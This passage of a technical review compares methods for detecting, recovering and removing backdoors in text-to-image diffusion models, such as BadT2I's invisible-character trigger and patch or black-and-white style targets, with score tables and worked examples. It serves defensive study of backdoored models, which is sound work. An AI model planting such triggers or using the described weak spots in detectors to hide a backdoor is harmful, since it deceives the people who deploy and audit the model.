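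At each of several steps, the detector subtracts the average change in the other tokens' maps from the change in the end token's map. It adds up the results and treats a low total as suspicious. For example, if the end token's map changes by 0.3 and the others change by 0.2 on average, that step adds 0.1 to the total. If the end token's map changes by only 0.1 and the others still average 0.2, the step adds −0.1.

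DAA-S also accounts for how the maps affect one another by treating them as a network in which similar maps have stronger links. DAA had an average AUROC of 87.67 over five attacks. In the SET experiments by Li and colleagues, DAA-I scored 87.6 on BadT2I and DAA-S scored 97.3.

How fast an attention map changes does not depend on whether the target is a patch or a style. But DAA assumes that the end token will behave unusually, which is a narrower assumption than NDDL's.

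*STEDiff* presents both a faster way to plant backdoors and a detector, STEDF. Planting a backdoor causes an unusual build-up of gradients, the adjustments made during training, and STEDF looks for traces of this in the model's weights. It combines these traces with differences between denoising steps. *STEDiff* reports detection rates of up to 99.8%. In the NDDL experiments by Li and colleagues, STEDF's AUROC on BadT2I was 99.4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 99.2 for NDDL, and 98.3 on SDXL, compared with 99.0 for NDDL.

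### Which of these scores apply to styles

BadT2I can plant a patch, style or object backdoor, so most of the high scores on it don't show whether patches or styles are harder to detect.

| Detector | AUROC on BadT2I | Target |
|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I, tested by Zhai and colleagues | 97.0 | Patch |
| NaviT2I, tested with SET | 99.9 | Not specified |
| NaviT2I, tested with NDDL | 96.9 | Not specified |
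| SET | 99.9 | Not specified |
| DAA-S, tested with SET | 97.3 | Not specified |
| NDDL | 99.2 | Not specified |
| STEDF, tested with NDDL | 99.4 | Not specified |

(The scores from the NDDL experiments are for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The others are for version 1.4.)

The SET and NDDL experiments also included the text-encoder attack, on which SET scored 99.6 and NDDL 98.1. Neither paper specifies whether the target was a style or a whole description, so these scores can't count as results for style backdoors.

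Of the scores given here, only NaviT2I's can be tied to a style target. Zhai and colleagues state the target of every attack they tested, and every style target came from the text-encoder attack. They didn't test NaviT2I on BadT2I's style backdoor, which would have allowed a direct comparison with BadT2I's patch backdoor.

These methods should be able to detect style backdoors, since none of them depends on the target covering a particular part of the picture. For SET, NDDL, DAA and STEDF, this is an inference from how they work, and a test with a named style target would be better evidence. Detectors also generally become less accurate when the trigger is less conspicuous, whatever it makes the model draw.

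NaviT2I's scores on BadT2I vary by only 3 points across the three sets of experiments, far less than T2IShield's or UFID's. If the groups did use different BadT2I targets, this would suggest that NaviT2I detects all of them well. But if they all used the patch, the similar scores would not show how well it detects style backdoors.

### Detection on transformer-based generators

NaviT2I only needs to compare layer outputs, so it can run on a transformer as well as a U-Net. Zhai and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with both versions of the text-encoder attack. When the trigger replaced the whole description, the AUROC was 99.9, the same as on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and accuracy was 88.7%. When the trigger changed the style, the AUROC was 82.8, 17 points lower than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and accuracy was 74.3%.

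On this model, the style is harder for NaviT2I to detect than a whole-image replacement. One possible reason is that the model is sensitive to small changes in the prompt. If masking an ordinary word already changes the activations a lot, a trigger has to change them even more to stand out. Replacing the whole description might change them enough, while adding a style might not.

The style backdoor might also have worked less reliably on the new model. Zhai and colleagues don't report its success rate there, so we can't tell whether the detector or the attack was weaker.

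Li and colleagues tested NDDL on the same model and on PixArt-α, another transformer. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, they measured joint attention instead of cross-attention. They again used the text-encoder attack without specifying the target.

| Detector | AUROC on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | AUROC on PixArt-α |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | 40.1 | 50.6 |
| NaviT2I | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| NDDL | 92.7 | 91.7 |

NDDL scored highest on both models, though below the 98.1 it scored against this attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Li and colleagues may have used a style as the target, since NaviT2I's 82.5 is very close to the 82.8 that Zhai and colleagues found for a style. But the match could be a coincidence, because the two groups' set-ups evidently differed in other ways. In Li and colleagues' Stable Diffusion 1.5 test, NaviT2I scored 89.1 on this attack, about 10 points lower than Zhai and colleagues found on that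 model for either target.

Neither group tested a patch on a transformer, so NaviT2I's lower score for styles on Stable Diffusion 3.5 can't be compared with a patch result.

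## Finding an unknown trigger

Detectors such as NaviT2I and NDDL examine one prompt at a time, so they can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. A person who has just downloaded a model would rather know earlier. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates a backdoor, without needing an example trigger. If the search succeeds, the defender learns that the model has a backdoor and gets a working trigger for it.

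### Searching the starting noise

The first inversion methods for diffusion models looked for noise triggers. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, start from what such a trigger has to do. At the noisiest step, $T$, the denoiser receives almost pure noise, and its predictions average out to about zero. If the noise contains a trigger $\tau$, a backdoored denoiser shifts its average prediction by some share $\lambda$ of the trigger. Elijah therefore starts from a random pattern and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

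$$L(\tau)=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)]-\lambda\tau\,\big\rVert.$$

Elijah then adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise and generates 16 pictures. It measures how noisy they are and calculates a "uniformity score", the average distance between pairs of pictures. A low score means the pictures are unusually alike, which suggests a backdoor.

An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. When they trained the final classifier on models with a different attack from the one under test, its accuracy was between 98% and 100%.

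*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses similarity both to search for the trigger and to judge the result. Its program generates pictures with a candidate pattern, converts them to vectors with CLIP, and adjusts the pattern to make the vectors more alike. It flags the model if at least half of the pictures form a group with cosine similarities above 0.9.

A clean model can fail this test too, because some odd patterns make it produce only black squares or static. Diff-Cleanse therefore penalises pictures with very low or very high entropy. With this penalty, its accuracy was between 97% and 100% on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy to between 51% and 75%, depending on the attack.

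Elijah did much worse when other groups tested it. An and colleagues had reported 100% accuracy on latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, but Jiang and colleagues measured 50%. In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that Elijah caught only about half of the models with Chou and colleagues' noise backdoor. In their TrojDiff test, it flagged every model, including the clean ones.

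One likely reason is the value of $\lambda$, which depends on the attacker's method and is unknown to the defender. Elijah sets it to 0.5. According to Mo and colleagues, that is a compromise between Chou and colleagues' attack, where the corresponding value approaches 1, and TrojDiff, where it is 0.

### Why similar pictures are a weak sign

Elijah and Diff-Cleanse both depend on the trigger making the generated images similar, so patches and styles should cause the same problem for them as for UFID.

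Elijah's score measures the distance between generated pictures. A backdoor that always produced the same picture would bring that distance close to zero, but a patch or a black and white style might reduce it only slightly. Suppose two pictures differ about equally everywhere. Giving both the same patch over a sixteenth of their area removes a sixteenth of the squared difference, so the Euclidean distance between them shrinks by only about 3%. Making both pictures black and white removes their differences in colour. If those made up a tenth of the squared difference, the distance would shrink by about 5%.

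Diff-Cleanse runs into this problem earlier, because it also uses similarity to guide its search. If the planted trigger barely makes the pictures more alike, similarity does little to steer the search towards it.

All of this is inferred from the formulas. An and colleagues used attacks whose target is one fixed picture, and neither group tested a patch or a style as the target.

In the closest test, by Jiang and colleagues, the target was a whole class of pictures, such as horses or handwritten sevens. Detection accuracy stayed at 100%. The recovered triggers produced the right class 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 100% when the same attack had a single target picture. So a similarity test can work even when the target pictures vary.

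But Jiang and colleagues lowered the similarity cut-off from 0.9 to 0.75 for these backdoors, and a defender who doesn't know the target wouldn't know to do that. CLIP also responds strongly to the subject that pictures of horses share, whereas pictures from a patch or style backdoor don't share a subject.

TERD avoids the problem by checking the recovered trigger instead of the generated images. It runs the denoiser on two different noise samples with the same candidate trigger and subtracts one prediction error from the other. The unknown share of the trigger is in both errors, so it cancels out. A penalty on small patterns keeps the search from returning an empty one.

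TERD then measures how far the recovered pattern would move the starting noise from its normal distribution. If the spread of the noise is unchanged, a value of $r$ at one point of the grid contributes $r^2/2$. TERD takes the average and the variance of these contributions over the grid:

| Recovered pattern | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1 everywhere | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 on a sixteenth of the grid, 0 elsewhere | 0.125 | 0.23 |

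A trigger that covers the whole grid raises the average, while a small patch mainly raises the variance. Using both numbers, TERD correctly classified all 100 clean and 120 backdoored models in each of its main tests. Its final decision doesn't use the target, so in principle TERD could also detect a noise trigger that produces a style.

Later work still uses the similarity test. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, found that Elijah and TERD perform well only when the trigger is simple, such as a white square. Their own method follows the trigger's effect over many denoising steps, but it also counts consistent pictures as evidence of a backdoor.

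### Why text is harder to search

These methods can't find triggers in the prompt, such as BadT2I's. Mo and colleagues left out text triggers, arguing that cleaning the text encoder or having a person inspect the input would easily stop such attacks. That is too optimistic, because BadT2I doesn't change the text encoder, and nobody can spot its zero-width space by reading the prompt.

Gradient descent works on noise because a program can change a value from 0.30 to 0.31 and improve the pattern a little at a time. Text tokens are discrete, so a program can't adjust "dog" by a small amount in the same way. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* gives this as one reason text triggers are harder to recover. Another is that an attacker can put the trigger before the prompt, after it, or in place of a word.

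The number of possible triggers also grows very quickly with trigger length. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, which a program can try one by one. But there are about 2.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and almost $3\times10^{23}$ sequences of five tokens, the length of BadT2I's sentence trigger "I like this photo."

Research on language models offers a partial solution. *Patronus* (2025) uses gradients to estimate which word swap would most improve a candidate trigger, makes the swap, and repeats. The search still requires a score that rises as the candidate gets closer to the real trigger.

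*TROPT* (2026) shows how much easier the search is when the desired output is known. Its program starts from a picture and finds a prompt whose CLIP vector matches the picture's. A defender looking for a backdoor has no such picture. Knowing that the target might be a patch or a style isn't enough, because the search needs a specific one.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. Chen and colleagues built a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt, so many different sentences can activate it. Searching for one string of tokens would be the wrong way to find such a trigger.

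### Scanning the whole vocabulary

A defender can avoid the question of what the target looks like by examining how the attacker changed the weights. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, do this for LoRAs, small add-on files that change some of a model's weights, for example to teach it a new character. Their program puts every token in CLIP's vocabulary into four simple templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. For a LoRA that changes the denoiser, it scores each token $w$ by

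$$S(w)=\text{median}\big(\lVert\Delta W_K h(w)\rVert_2\,\lVert\Delta W_V h(w)\rVert_2\big).$$

Here $h(w)$ is the token's text vector, and $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ are the LoRA's changes to the cross-attention key and value weights. The median is over layers and templates. For a LoRA that changes the text encoder, the score is how far the token's vector moves.

The method works because the same trigger appears in many training examples. Each example adjusts the weights partly in the direction of the trigger's vector, and these adjustments add up, so the LoRA responds more strongly to the trigger than to unrelated tokens. A scan takes only 0.4 to 3.4 seconds because it generates no images.

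Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored and 840 harmless LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their program flagged 96.6% of the backdoored LoRAs and 11.0% of the harmless ones. The table shows how often the program found a trigger token in four of their seven settings, with 120 backdoored LoRAs in each. For comparison, the table includes NaviT2I, which received a prompt that already contained the trigger.

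| Attack | Ranked first | In the top five | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object target | 74.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| MasqLoRA, style target | 82.5% | 100% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, common keyword as trigger | 82.5% | 98.3% | 6.7% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret keyword as trigger | 100% | 100% | 16.7% |

Within the same attack, the scan ranked a trigger token first more often for styles than for objects, which is direct evidence that a style target doesn't hide the trigger. Liu and Zhang don't report patches separately, so it's unclear how they compare with styles. NaviT2I's results vary far more with the attack than with the target.

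If 10 out of 1,000 LoRAs had backdoors, the scan would flag nearly all 10, but also about 108 harmless ones. A user could then try the top five tokens for each flagged LoRA and check the pictures for an unexpected patch or missing colour, which should be easy to notice.

BadT2I doesn't come as a LoRA, but a defender with the original Stable Diffusion could subtract its weights from those of the backdoored model and scan the difference in the same way. This might work, though Liu and Zhang tested only LoRAs.

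### Finding the trigger in a flagged prompt

The search is much smaller once a detector has flagged a prompt, since the trigger is probably one or more of the prompt's words. Li and colleagues, who developed NDDL, replace the words one at a time and see how far the detector's suspicion score falls.

The replacements are words with little meaning, such as "the", "some" and "with". Even these can disturb the score, so the program first tries them in clean prompts and keeps only those that barely change it. For each word $i$ in the flagged prompt $p$, it then calculates

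$$C_i=S(p)-\text{median}_{v}\,S(p^{(i\to v)}),$$

where $S$ is the detector's score and $p^{(i\to v)}$ is the prompt with word $i$ replaced by $v$. If $C_i$ is above a threshold, the program marks the word as part of the trigger.

Suppose a flagged prompt scores 1.0. Replacing the trigger with three different words gives scores of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60, so the median is 0.20 and the drop is 0.80. Replacing "dog" gives 0.90, 0.95 and 1.05, so the median is 0.95 and the drop is only 0.05. Using the median limits the effect of a single outlier, such as the replacement that scored 0.60.

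Li and colleagues measured exact recovery, the share of triggered prompts in which the method identified every trigger token. These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Trigger | Attack | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | BadT2I | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens | MasqLoRA | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character | Text-encoder attack | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
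| Sentence | BadT2I | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

Sentence triggers are harder to find partly because they have more tokens. If NDDL had a 98.8% chance of finding each of five tokens independently, it would find all five 94% of the time. The actual rate is 89.2%, so something else must contribute. Perhaps some prompts still activate the backdoor after losing one word of the sentence, so replacing that word barely lowers the score.

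On the larger SDXL, NDDL exactly recovered 98.2% of one-token triggers and 84.3% of sentence triggers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer model, it exactly recovered 87.5% of triggers from the text-encoder attack, compared with 75.5% for NaviT2I.

As with NDDL's detection scores, none of these figures can be tied to a style, because Li and colleagues don't specify the targets. The only result for a named style target is NaviT2I's 100% in Liu and Zhang's experiment, which counted finding any one token of a trigger as a success. That is easier than exact recovery, which requires finding all of them.

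Word replacement has no obvious reason to work less well for styles, provided the detector's score responds to them.

### Why repair a model if the trigger is known?

Two repair methods have results for both pixel and style backdoors, one from *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* and the other from *Sealing The Backdoor*, by Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues. Both assume that the defender knows the trigger, so someone has to find it first. If a search recovered only four of the five tokens in a trigger sentence, the defender would have to attempt the repair with an incomplete trigger.

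One objection to this assumption is that a defender who knows the trigger could simply delete it from every prompt. Filtering takes little computation, leaves the model unchanged, and works equally well for patches and styles, because the model never receives the trigger. A company that controls all the prompts reaching its model would have little reason to use any other defence against BadT2I's invisible character.

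The filter is separate from the weights, however. If the company publishes the weights, or another developer builds on them, the backdoor will still be there but the filter may not be. Repairing the weights protects everyone who uses them later.

Filtering is also clumsy when the trigger is made of ordinary words. Li and colleagues tested triggers including "beautiful cat" and "cool car". Deleting those phrases would remove the subject the user asked for, and rewording them would take some care because similar words may also activate the backdoor.

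Liu and Zhang found that most of the trigger fragments and neighbouring tokens their scan ranked highly also activated the backdoor. A filter for one exact word would miss these variants, and a longer list would interfere with more harmless prompts. There may be no usable list for a backdoor that responds to meaning, like Chen and colleagues'.

These reasons justify repairing a model only if the repair also stops the trigger's variants. Retraining a model to ignore one exact string would protect it little better than a filter would, and might also damage its ordinary images.

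An and colleagues had a similar problem with noise triggers. The patterns recovered by their method, Elijah, usually differed from the planted ones but still activated the backdoor. Repairing the model with 20 updates stopped the planted trigger from working, but a second search found another pattern that still produced the target. The researchers then added training on clean images, either real or generated by the model, so that they could train for longer without harming its normal output. A fair test of a repaired text-to-image model would likewise include parts and close variants of the trigger, along with a new search for anything that still works.

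## Removing a backdoor by masking the affected region

A defender who knows the trigger can generate pictures with and without it, see where they differ, and put normal content back in that region. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, April 2025) introduced a method based on this idea. The method, Spatial Attention Unlearning (SAU), removed the patch from every test picture but only partly undid a black-and-white style.

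### How SAU repairs a picture

SAU first needs latents from two sets of pictures, one generated from clean prompts and one from prompts with the trigger. It averages each set and subtracts:

$$h_t=\mu_p-\mu_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_{p,i}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_{c,i}.$$

Here $h_{p,i}$ is a triggered ("poisoned") latent, $h_{c,i}$ is a clean one, and $N$ is the number of pictures in each set. The size of the difference at each position gives an activation map, $A_t=\lVert h_t\rVert_2$, which should be brightest where the trigger changes the picture most.

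SAU then compares the latent of a new picture, $h_i$, with this map:

$$S=\cos(h_i,A_t).$$

This formula can't work as printed. Cosine similarity requires two vectors with the same number of entries, but a Stable Diffusion latent has four numbers at each position and $A_t$ has only one. Jha and colleagues describe $S$ as showing how closely each latent vector matches the trigger's features, so they probably meant to compare $h_i$ with $h_t$, which also has four numbers at each position.

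Even then, cosine similarity ignores magnitude. Outside the patch, $h_t$ is close to zero but still points in some direction. If that direction were random, about 5% of positions would score above 0.8 by chance. BadT2I's patch covers 256 of the latent's 4,096 cells, so a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly select about 200 of the other 3,840. Multiplying the similarity by $A_t$ would solve this, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

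Thresholding the similarity map gives two masks:

$$m_p=\mathbb{1}(S>\tau_1),\qquad m_s=\mathbb{1}(\mathcal{G}(S,\sigma)>\tau_2).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathcal{G}$ is a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$. The primary mask $m_p$ covers the strongly affected region. The secondary mask $m_s$ comes from a blurred copy of the map, so it can also cover the surrounding area.

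To soften the edges of each mask, SAU subtracts 0.5 from its values, multiplies them by a constant $\beta$ and applies a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The edges stay almost as sharp because the masks contain only ones and zeros, and with $\beta=10$ every 1 becomes 0.993 and every 0 becomes 0.007. A smaller $\beta$ would bring these two values closer together, but it would also weaken the correction inside the mask and apply more of it outside.

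The next step blends the clean latent into the triggered one, using the smoothed masks:

$$h_{final}=h_p(1-m_p)(1-m_s)+\alpha\,h_c\,m_p+0.5\,\alpha\,h_c\,m_s.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In an ordinary blend, the weights on the two latents add up to 1 everywhere. Here they don't, as the table shows for masks of exactly 0 or 1:

| Position | Weight on triggered latent | Weight on clean latent | Total if α = 1 |
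|---|---|---|---|
| In both masks | 0 | 1.5α | 1.5 |
| In the secondary mask only | 0 | 0.5α | 0.5 |
| In neither mask | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No single value of $\alpha$ fixes this, because the centre of the patch needs 2/3 and the surrounding area needs 2. With $\alpha=1$, SAU would halve the latent values in a ring around the patch. This should wash that area out, because a latent of all zeros in Stable Diffusion decodes to one average colour, according to *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (Arias, Solà and colleagues, 2025). Since Jha and colleagues report high image quality, their program may well use different weights from the printed ones.

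Finally, SAU blurs the whole latent to hide any remaining seams, which also softens the areas the masks were supposed to protect. Each latent cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, so even a narrow blur could remove fine detail. Jha and colleagues don't give the blur widths, the thresholds, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, which makes the method hard to reproduce.

Blending two latents with a scaled-down mask also does not give the same result as blending the finished pictures, because each part of a latent carries information about its surroundings (*Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, 2025). BadT2I's patch is a favourable case because its edges line up exactly with the latent grid, but some trace could still remain along the border.

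### An edit to the picture, not the model

In the blending formula, $h_c$ has to be one particular clean latent, but the paper doesn't explain how to get it for a new picture. The obvious way is to run the same prompt without the trigger, from the same starting noise. A latent from another prompt would put a piece of an unrelated picture in the corner, and the average $\mu_c$ would put a featureless blur there.

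If this reading is right, SAU has to generate a clean version of every picture it repairs. The defender could give the user that clean version instead, so SAU would offer little advantage over deleting the trigger from the prompt, even for a patch.

None of SAU's formulas changes the model's weights, despite the word "unlearning" in the method's name, so anyone who runs the same model without SAU still gets the patch. Jha and colleagues mention adjusting attention weights in their introduction, but their formulas contain no attention weights and no training loss.

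*Backdoor Sentinel* groups SAU with methods that unlearn a known trigger, and objects that these methods depend on finding the trigger accurately. The objection applies whether or not SAU changes the weights. If the defender knows only part of the trigger, the supposedly clean prompt will still contain the rest, and the "clean" latent may contain the patch.

### The test set-up

*Sealing The Backdoor*, by the same five researchers as SAU, proposes a retraining method called SKD-CAG. They used nearly the same set-up for both papers. The model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the data were 10,000 captioned pictures from MS-COCO. They planted two BadT2I backdoors, one that put a patch in the top left corner and one that turned pictures black and white. The defender knows the trigger and has the backdoored weights, but has neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the model.

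Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report that the trigger for the patch was the visible phrase "New Trigger" rather than BadT2I's invisible character. The example prompts in both papers include "A majestic castle on a hill" and "Starry night sky", with the trigger in front.

The main measure is removal accuracy, the share of triggered prompts that give clean pictures after the repair. In the SKD-CAG tests, people judged whether the patch or style was present in pictures from 100 random prompts. Jha and colleagues tested SAU on the patch with more than 100 pictures, but don't say who judged them.

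Removal accuracy counts triggers that never worked as successful removals. At the success rates that Zhai and colleagues originally measured for BadT2I, a defence that did nothing would score 2.2% on the landscape patch and 24.3% on the black and white style. This difference of about 22 points would make the style look easier to remove than it is. Neither paper gives success rates for its own backdoored models, so the actual difference could be larger or smaller.

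### Complete removal for the patch, no figure for the style

SAU's removal accuracy on the patch was 100% across 100 pictures, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. SAU was therefore not clearly better than fine-tuning on the original pictures, which scored 97%.

Jha and colleagues also measured picture quality with CLIP-IQA, a metric based on CLIP. The backdoored model scored 0.6496, and SAU raised the score to 0.7023. They don't report a score for the model before the attack, so we can't tell whether the repair fully restored the original quality.

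In the abstract, they call this number a "CLIP score", which usually refers to how well a picture matches its prompt. They also describe the repaired pictures as semantically aligned, but CLIP-IQA doesn't measure alignment, because a sharp, attractive picture of the wrong subject could score well.

For the black and white style, they report only "partial mitigation" and some example pictures, with no removal accuracy or quality score. Partial mitigation could mean that SAU fully restored the colour in some pictures, or restored some of the colour in most of them. In the second case, a strict judge might count no pictures as clean.

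The abstract lists pixel and style backdoors together and then claims 100% trigger removal, so someone who read only the abstract would conclude that SAU handles styles as well as patches. Jha and colleagues limit the 100% to pixel backdoors in the introduction, and they acknowledge in the conclusion that SAU worked less well on styles. The submission record lists a single version, from 21 April 2025, with the broader claim in the abstract.

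Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues compared SKD-CAG with several other methods on both backdoors but didn't include SAU, so their later paper doesn't give the missing figure.

### Why averaging finds a patch but misses lost colour

Jha and colleagues attribute the weaker result to style affecting the whole picture, which leaves the map, like the attention map of an ideal style trigger, with no particular region to highlight. Another possible cause, based on the formulas, is that changes in colour can cancel out when SAU averages them. The rest of this explanation is reasoning from the method, with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it on SAU.

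Arias and colleagues encoded 300 plain coloured images with Stable Diffusion's encoder. In the colour space formed by the resulting latents, greys lay near the centre and the hues formed a circle around them. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Flux, where the angle gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation. Removing the colour from a picture therefore moves every position in its latent towards the centre, in a direction that depends on the hue.

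Stable Diffusion's fourth latent channel mostly runs from blue at low values to orange at high values. In *Decoding latents to RGB without upscaling*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user worked out a rough conversion for version 1.4 in which raising this channel by 1 lowers blue by 0.473 but red by only 0.184.

This example uses one position in the top left corner of four pictures. For simplicity, we assume that grey is 0 in this channel and that the patch is 3.0 at that position.

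| Clean picture at this position | Clean value | Change with the patch | Change with black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | −2.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 |
| Orange sunset | 1.8 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| Blue car | −1.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Brick wall | 1.6 | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| **Average** | **0.1** | **+2.9** | **−0.1** |

The patch gives all four pictures the same new value, and the average change there is large. Outside the patch, the triggered and clean pictures should be nearly alike, so the average change is close to zero. The activation map shows a bright square in the corner, which SAU can mask.

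Turning the pictures black and white changes each value by 1.6 on average if the direction of the change is ignored. The signed changes average only −0.1, because the blue pictures move one way and the orange ones the other. SAU averages the changes before measuring their size, so the map would show almost no change at a position where every picture lost its colour.

With real photographs, the differences wouldn't cancel so neatly. Skies tend to be at the top, for instance, so the averaged difference might show a loss of blue there. SAU could then restore the sky's colour but leave a red car below it grey. A mask like this would produce the kind of diffuse, partial correction that Jha and colleagues describe.

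Subtracting the averaged difference can't restore the missing colours either. Subtracting −0.1 from the grey value of 0 gives 0.1 in all four pictures, a faint orange tint even where the sky should be blue. The same happens with a patch, where subtracting 2.9 from 3.0 also leaves 0.1 in every picture. The averaged difference can show where the patch is, but only the clean latent contains the original values.

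### Whole-image changes that an average could undo

A change that covers the whole picture can still show up in an average. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a constant to one latent channel at every position. The decoded picture changed colour but kept its content, as long as the constant was small. They found this in models from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Flux 2.

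If a style backdoor only added such a tint, it would change every picture by the same amount at every position. The averaged difference would then equal the tint, and subtracting it would restore the original colours without a mask. A black-and-white style is harder to undo because the change depends on the original colours. A blue sky and an orange sunset can become the same grey, and no fixed correction can restore both.

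Watercolour and oil painting would probably behave more like black and white, since brushstrokes follow the shapes in each picture. SAU's authors tested neither.

### Masks made separately for each picture

A defender could avoid the cancellation by measuring the size of the change in each picture before averaging. In the example, this would give 1.6 for black and white instead of 0.1. A defender could also make a separate mask for each picture, as the image editor DiffEdit does. *InstructEdit* (2023) describes how DiffEdit runs the denoiser with two prompts, takes the absolute difference between the two noise predictions, and thresholds the result.

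If DiffEdit's approach compared the triggered and clean prompts, it would probably mark the parts of a picture that lose the most colour. It might leave out clouds and roads, which were already nearly grey, but in a colourful picture the mask would still cover almost everything.

The defender could also select channels instead of positions, copying only the colour channels from the clean latent. This wouldn't completely separate colour from content. When Arias and colleagues decoded grey pictures of simple shapes from one channel at a time, the third channel preserved almost none of the structure, but the fourth preserved more than half. Santamaria and colleagues also found that large changes to the colour channels alter a picture's edges and textures. Copying the fourth channel would therefore bring in some of the clean picture's shapes, which could clash with the triggered picture if the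 two had different layouts.

All of these versions still take the missing colours from the clean latent. If the mask covers the whole picture and the weights add up to 1, the blending formula reduces to

$$h_{final}=h_c.$$

SAU would then score close to 100% on black and white too, but only by replacing the triggered picture with a slightly blurred copy of the one made from the clean prompt. Deleting the trigger before generation gives the same picture without the blur and takes only one generation.

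## Removing a backdoor by retraining the model on its own clean behaviour

A defender who knows the trigger can get a clean picture by leaving the trigger out of the prompt. SAU uses these clean pictures to correct outputs one at a time. A defender can instead retrain the model to produce the clean picture even when the trigger is present. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues published a method for this in August 2025, called self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance (SKD-CAG).

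The method exploits BadT2I's regularisation loss, which trains the backdoored model to match the clean one on ordinary prompts so that users won't notice anything wrong. For every triggered prompt, the backdoored model can therefore already produce the right image, which is the one it draws when the trigger is removed. This means the defender doesn't need a clean copy of the model.

### How SKD-CAG works

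The defender makes two copies of the backdoored denoiser. One stays frozen and acts as the teacher, and the other is the student. The training program then repeats these steps:

1. It gives the teacher a clean prompt, such as "a dog in a park".
2. It gives the student the same prompt with the trigger added.
3. It compares their noise predictions and their cross-attention maps.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to make the differences smaller.

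The text encoder stays as it was, because BadT2I changes only the denoiser. The loss for the noise predictions is

$$L_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(i,j,k)-P_{\text{student}}(i,j,k)\big)^2,$$

where $P$ is a noise prediction with width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ channels. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this is an average over 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers.

This is close to BadT2I's style loss, except that the teacher receives the plain caption without style words. If the backdoored model predicts 0.30 at some point with the trigger and 0.38 without it, the student is trained to move its prediction with the trigger from 0.30 to 0.38.

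Unlike SAU, this loss doesn't depend on finding the affected region. An error of 0.4 in a sixteenth of the picture gives the same average squared error as an error of 0.1 everywhere. Changes in colour can't cancel out, because the loss squares each difference before averaging.

The second loss compares the attention maps:

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{NWH}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\big(M^{n}_{\text{teacher}}(i,j)-M^{n}_{\text{student}}(i,j)\big)^2.$$

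$M^n$ is the map of token $n$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $W$ and $H$ are now the width and height of the map. The total loss is a weighted average:

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha L_{\text{attn}}.$$

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues added the attention loss to protect the rest of the picture. In their examples, training on the predictions alone removed the patch but also noticeably changed the picture around it. With the attention loss, the repaired pictures looked much more like the originals.

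Neither loss covers prompts without the trigger, so ordinary pictures could change during the repair. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of self-distillation to language models, and adds a term that also trains the student to match the teacher's prediction on each clean input. This term serves the same purpose as BadT2I's regularisation loss, but uses the backdoored model as the reference instead of the clean one.

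### What to do with the trigger's own attention map

The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no map to compare with the student's map for it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- **Scattering.** The target is random Gaussian noise, meant to spread the trigger's attention over the whole picture.
- **Blanking.** The target is a black image, meant to reduce the trigger's attention to nothing.
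- **Random word.** The program puts a random word where the trigger would be in the clean prompt, and uses that word's map as the target.

They compared these versions with three other repairs on one patch backdoor and one black-and-white style backdoor, using almost the same set-up as for SAU. The table gives the removal accuracy of each repair.

| Repair | Patch | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 97% | 81% |
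| Concept erasure | 20% | 59% |
| Self-distillation alone | 97% | 90% |
| SKD-CAG, scattering | 100% | 85% |
| SKD-CAG, blanking | 98% | 93% |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 45% | 76% |

Four of the six repairs worked better on the patch than on the style. The other two, concept erasure and the random-word version, worked better on the style, by 39 and 31 points.

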